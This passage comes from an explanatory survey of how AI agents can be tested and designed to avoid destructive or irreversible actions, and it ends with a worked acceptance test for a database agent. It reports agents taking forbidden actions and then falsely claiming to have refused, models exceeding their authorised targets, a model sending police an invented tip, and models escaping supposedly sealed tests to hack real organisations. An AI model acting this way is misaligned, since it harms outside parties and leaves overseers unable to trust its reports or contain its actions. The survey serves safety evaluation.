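Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18. Five of the six did worse in the shop, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

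In a separate set of airline runs, the full method raised the reward by 0.080, and a version that blocked almost every change raised it by 0.087. The experiment therefore doesn't show that searching for an undo is better than blocking changes. It also doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody checked which of the blocked calls would have done harm.

*Revisable by Design* uses four classes for a different purpose, to work out how much is lost when a user changes their mind partway through a task. The table applies each scheme's definitions to the same five actions.

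| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | *Revisable by Design* | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | R0 | Idempotent (nothing to undo) | No score needed |
| Create a private file | R1 | Reversible | w |
| Book a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee | R2 | Compensable | w(1 − ℓ) |
| Send an email | R4 | Compensable | 0 |
| Delete data that have no backup | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

The schemes classify email differently because *Revisable by Design* counts sending a correction as compensation. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but a correction can't undo the disclosure if the email contained customers' medical records. A leaked password falls in between because the owner can change it, but this helps only if they learn of the leak before an intruder uses it.

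*Revisable by Design* also argues that the difficulty of undoing these actions comes from the tools, so a better planner cannot remove it. For example, no planner can unsend an email that has arrived. The remedy is to change the tools. For the database, a designer could replace "delete" with a command that hides the data for 30 days and lets the agent restore them.

### Training agents to ask first

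A designer can enforce labels with a gate outside the model, or train the model to follow them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried the second approach in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, using EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars and tasks. They label a tool "destructive" if it deletes data, reaches other people or spends money. A program replays each run and counts the destructive calls that the agent made without first proposing them to the user and getting approval.

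The original model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After supervised training on correct runs, it made none. The researchers then tested it in an online shop with 17 tools that it had never seen.

Some training runs also included bad examples, such as deleting a meeting when the agent should have asked. Unlikelihood training and negative preference optimisation (NPO) make the bad action less likely, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the good action to the bad one. A control model had the same number of extra training steps, but with good examples only.

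| Version | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4% | 7 |
| Supervised training | 82.6% | 24 |
| Control: more supervised training | 83.7% | 24 |
| With unlikelihood training | 62.9% | 16 |
| With NPO | 71.3% | 16 |
| With DPO | 67.1% | 5 |
| Supervised, with effect labels in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Supervised, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |

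Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the bad examples added nothing. This is right for task success, since no method that used them beat the control on new kinds of task. But DPO deserves more credit for its result on irreversible actions. It made 19 fewer unconfirmed calls than the control and failed about 91 more tasks, or roughly five for each call avoided. An owner who would rather have five failed tasks than one unconfirmed purchase should prefer the DPO version. However, the DPO figure comes from a single training run, and when the researchers repeated NPO, its count of unconfirmed calls went from 16 to 53.

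Supervised training improved the agent's work in the shop but made it less careful than the original model. When the task was to buy something, the first two supervised versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. In one run, the agent made a properly confirmed purchase, then placed the order twice more because the customer disliked the wording of its reply.

The researchers say this happened because the models never saw the effect labels during training, so they learned to ask before using particular tools instead of before any destructive action. Adding the labels to the descriptions and renaming the tools in a third of the office examples reduced the count only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

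Three other small models showed the same pattern, making 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls in the shop before supervised training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. The starting figures may be low partly because these models solved only 8% to 14% of the tasks. One later version had a perfect safety record in the shop because it made only about one call per hundred tasks.

All these models have at most four billion parameters, so larger ones may generalise better. The simulated user also approved every proposal, including proposals to act on the wrong item.

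In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the new model for leaving them alone. The score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous model to 0.88, according to a table reproduced by OwnYourAI. The training may not account for the whole increase, because OpenAI also added instructions telling the model to ask about conflicting edits, and other differences between the models may have contributed.

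### Testing whether agents know when to stop

An agent can avoid deleting a database by refusing every task, so a useful test has to include tasks that the agent should carry out. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks, with the two versions in each pair differing in a single detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other, for example because an instruction is ambiguous, a tool has failed or the action turns out to be risky. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

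The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should have acted, but held back in only 59% of those where they should not have. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may understate what current agents can do.

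In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where it should have held back, the agent took the forbidden action and then claimed to have refused. Of these runs, 98 were on tasks that asked for a change, about 4% of all runs on such tasks. The rate was about 10% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for GPT-5.2. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A tester who read only the agent's final message could easily count such a run as a correct refusal.

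In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after that reason had appeared in a tool's output. Agents often failed for reasons other than not noticing the problem, so better warnings alone may not be enough to prevent these failures.

Laboratories also run tests and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office tasks. It also gave both models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that Astra triggered about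 half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

Anthropic's results also show an improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of destructive behaviour in coding tests was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's output in these tests, so the rates don't measure how often either model would act destructively in ordinary use.

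These comparisons help a designer choose between models, but they don't give the probability that a particular agent will delete a particular database. Even a model with no failures in 50 trials could have a true failure rate of almost 6%.

### Two incidents

On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was supposed to make up example tasks on random web pages and perform them. Its instructions barred it from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

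Waghmare and Sufi's definitions put the tip in R4 because the agent deliberately sent content to outsiders. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it, but it stays in R4 because Waghmare and Sufi classify calls on the assumption that they succeed. Under *Revisable by Design*, the tip would count as compensable because Anthropic could send a correction, though this would have been little help to a detective who had spent the intervening two months following up the tip.

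The incident also shows a practical difficulty with labelling. An agent usually submits a form by clicking a button, and the same "click" tool also opens menus and closes pop-ups. If the label depends only on the tool's name, the agent must either ask before every click or submit forms without asking, so the gate has to take into account what each button does.

In the second case, Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that they compromised three real organisations. One model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed, and removing it did not undo what it had already done there.

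Uploading a file inside a sealed test is restorable, because nobody outside can receive it. The same call on the real internet is R4. A label can therefore be correct for the environment the designer has in mind but wrong for the one the agent is in, so checking the labels includes checking that the test is sealed.

### A worked acceptance test for the database agent

Suppose the owner of a customer database wants to know whether an agent is safe enough to manage it. The first step is to list the actions the agent can take and decide what has to happen before each one.

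| Call | Class | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Read rows inside the system | R0 | None |
| Edit a private file after saving a copy | R1 | Check that the copy exists, and tell the owner afterwards |
| Clear a cache that the agent can rebuild at a known cost | R2 | Confirmation, or an agreed budget |
| Delete data that only an engineer can restore | R3 | Confirmation every time |
| Change who has access | R3 | Confirmation every time |
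| Delete data that have no backup | R4 | Explicit permission for this deletion |
| Send private data outside, or contact an unapproved address after reading them | R4 | Explicit permission for this recipient |
| Schedule any of these for later | Same as the scheduled action | Same as the scheduled action |

A request for confirmation should name the data, give the reason for the change and state who, if anyone, can restore them.

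The second step is to run the agent on throwaway copies, with the same tools and permissions it will have in use. The tasks should come in pairs, so that some deletions are legitimate and the agent has to carry them out. The tester checks the tool log and the database after each run, and counts any of these as a failure:

- an R3 or R4 call without valid confirmation, even if a gate blocked it or it happened to do no harm;
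- a confirmed call on the wrong data, or one where the agent misdescribed the backup;
- a second destructive call based on a confirmation that covered only one;
- a claim to have refused after acting;
- a restoration that erases somebody's later work.

Refusing a legitimate task goes in a separate count, because it makes the agent less useful but does not destroy anything.

The third step is to decide how many trials to run. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound is therefore about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

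| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 real occasions at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 475,000 | 1% |

The tester has to choose in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the bound too optimistic. If a developer changes the agent to fix a failure, the count starts again from zero.

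If the agent will face m occasions on which it could destroy the data, and the owner accepts a total risk q of losing it, the test needs about 3m/q trials, all without data loss. For 100 occasions and a total risk of 1%, that is about 30,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials and the bound is nearly 10%. A tester should therefore vary the wording, the files, the backups and the order of requests, and include connected sequences in which an early mistake affects later tasks.

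Testing the agent and the gate separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. If 3,000 trials without a failure show that the agent attempts an unconfirmed deletion at most 0.1% of the time, and 300 more show that the gate misses at most 1% of such attempts, the combined rate would be at most 0.001%, which would take 300,000 trials to test directly. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the gate is no more likely to miss the agent's own attempts than the ones used to test it. If somebody has mislabelled a clean-up script as harmless, the agent may run it without asking and the gate may let it through for the same reason. A backup that the agent has no permission to touch would still protect against data loss in that case, but not against leaks.

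Even the result of a test with no violations applies only to situations like those tested. In EffectWorld, the first supervised version of Qwen3-4B had no violations in 498 office tasks, which would put its failure rate below about 0.6%. The same model made 37 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks. The database owner should therefore repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new model, a new tool or wider permissions.
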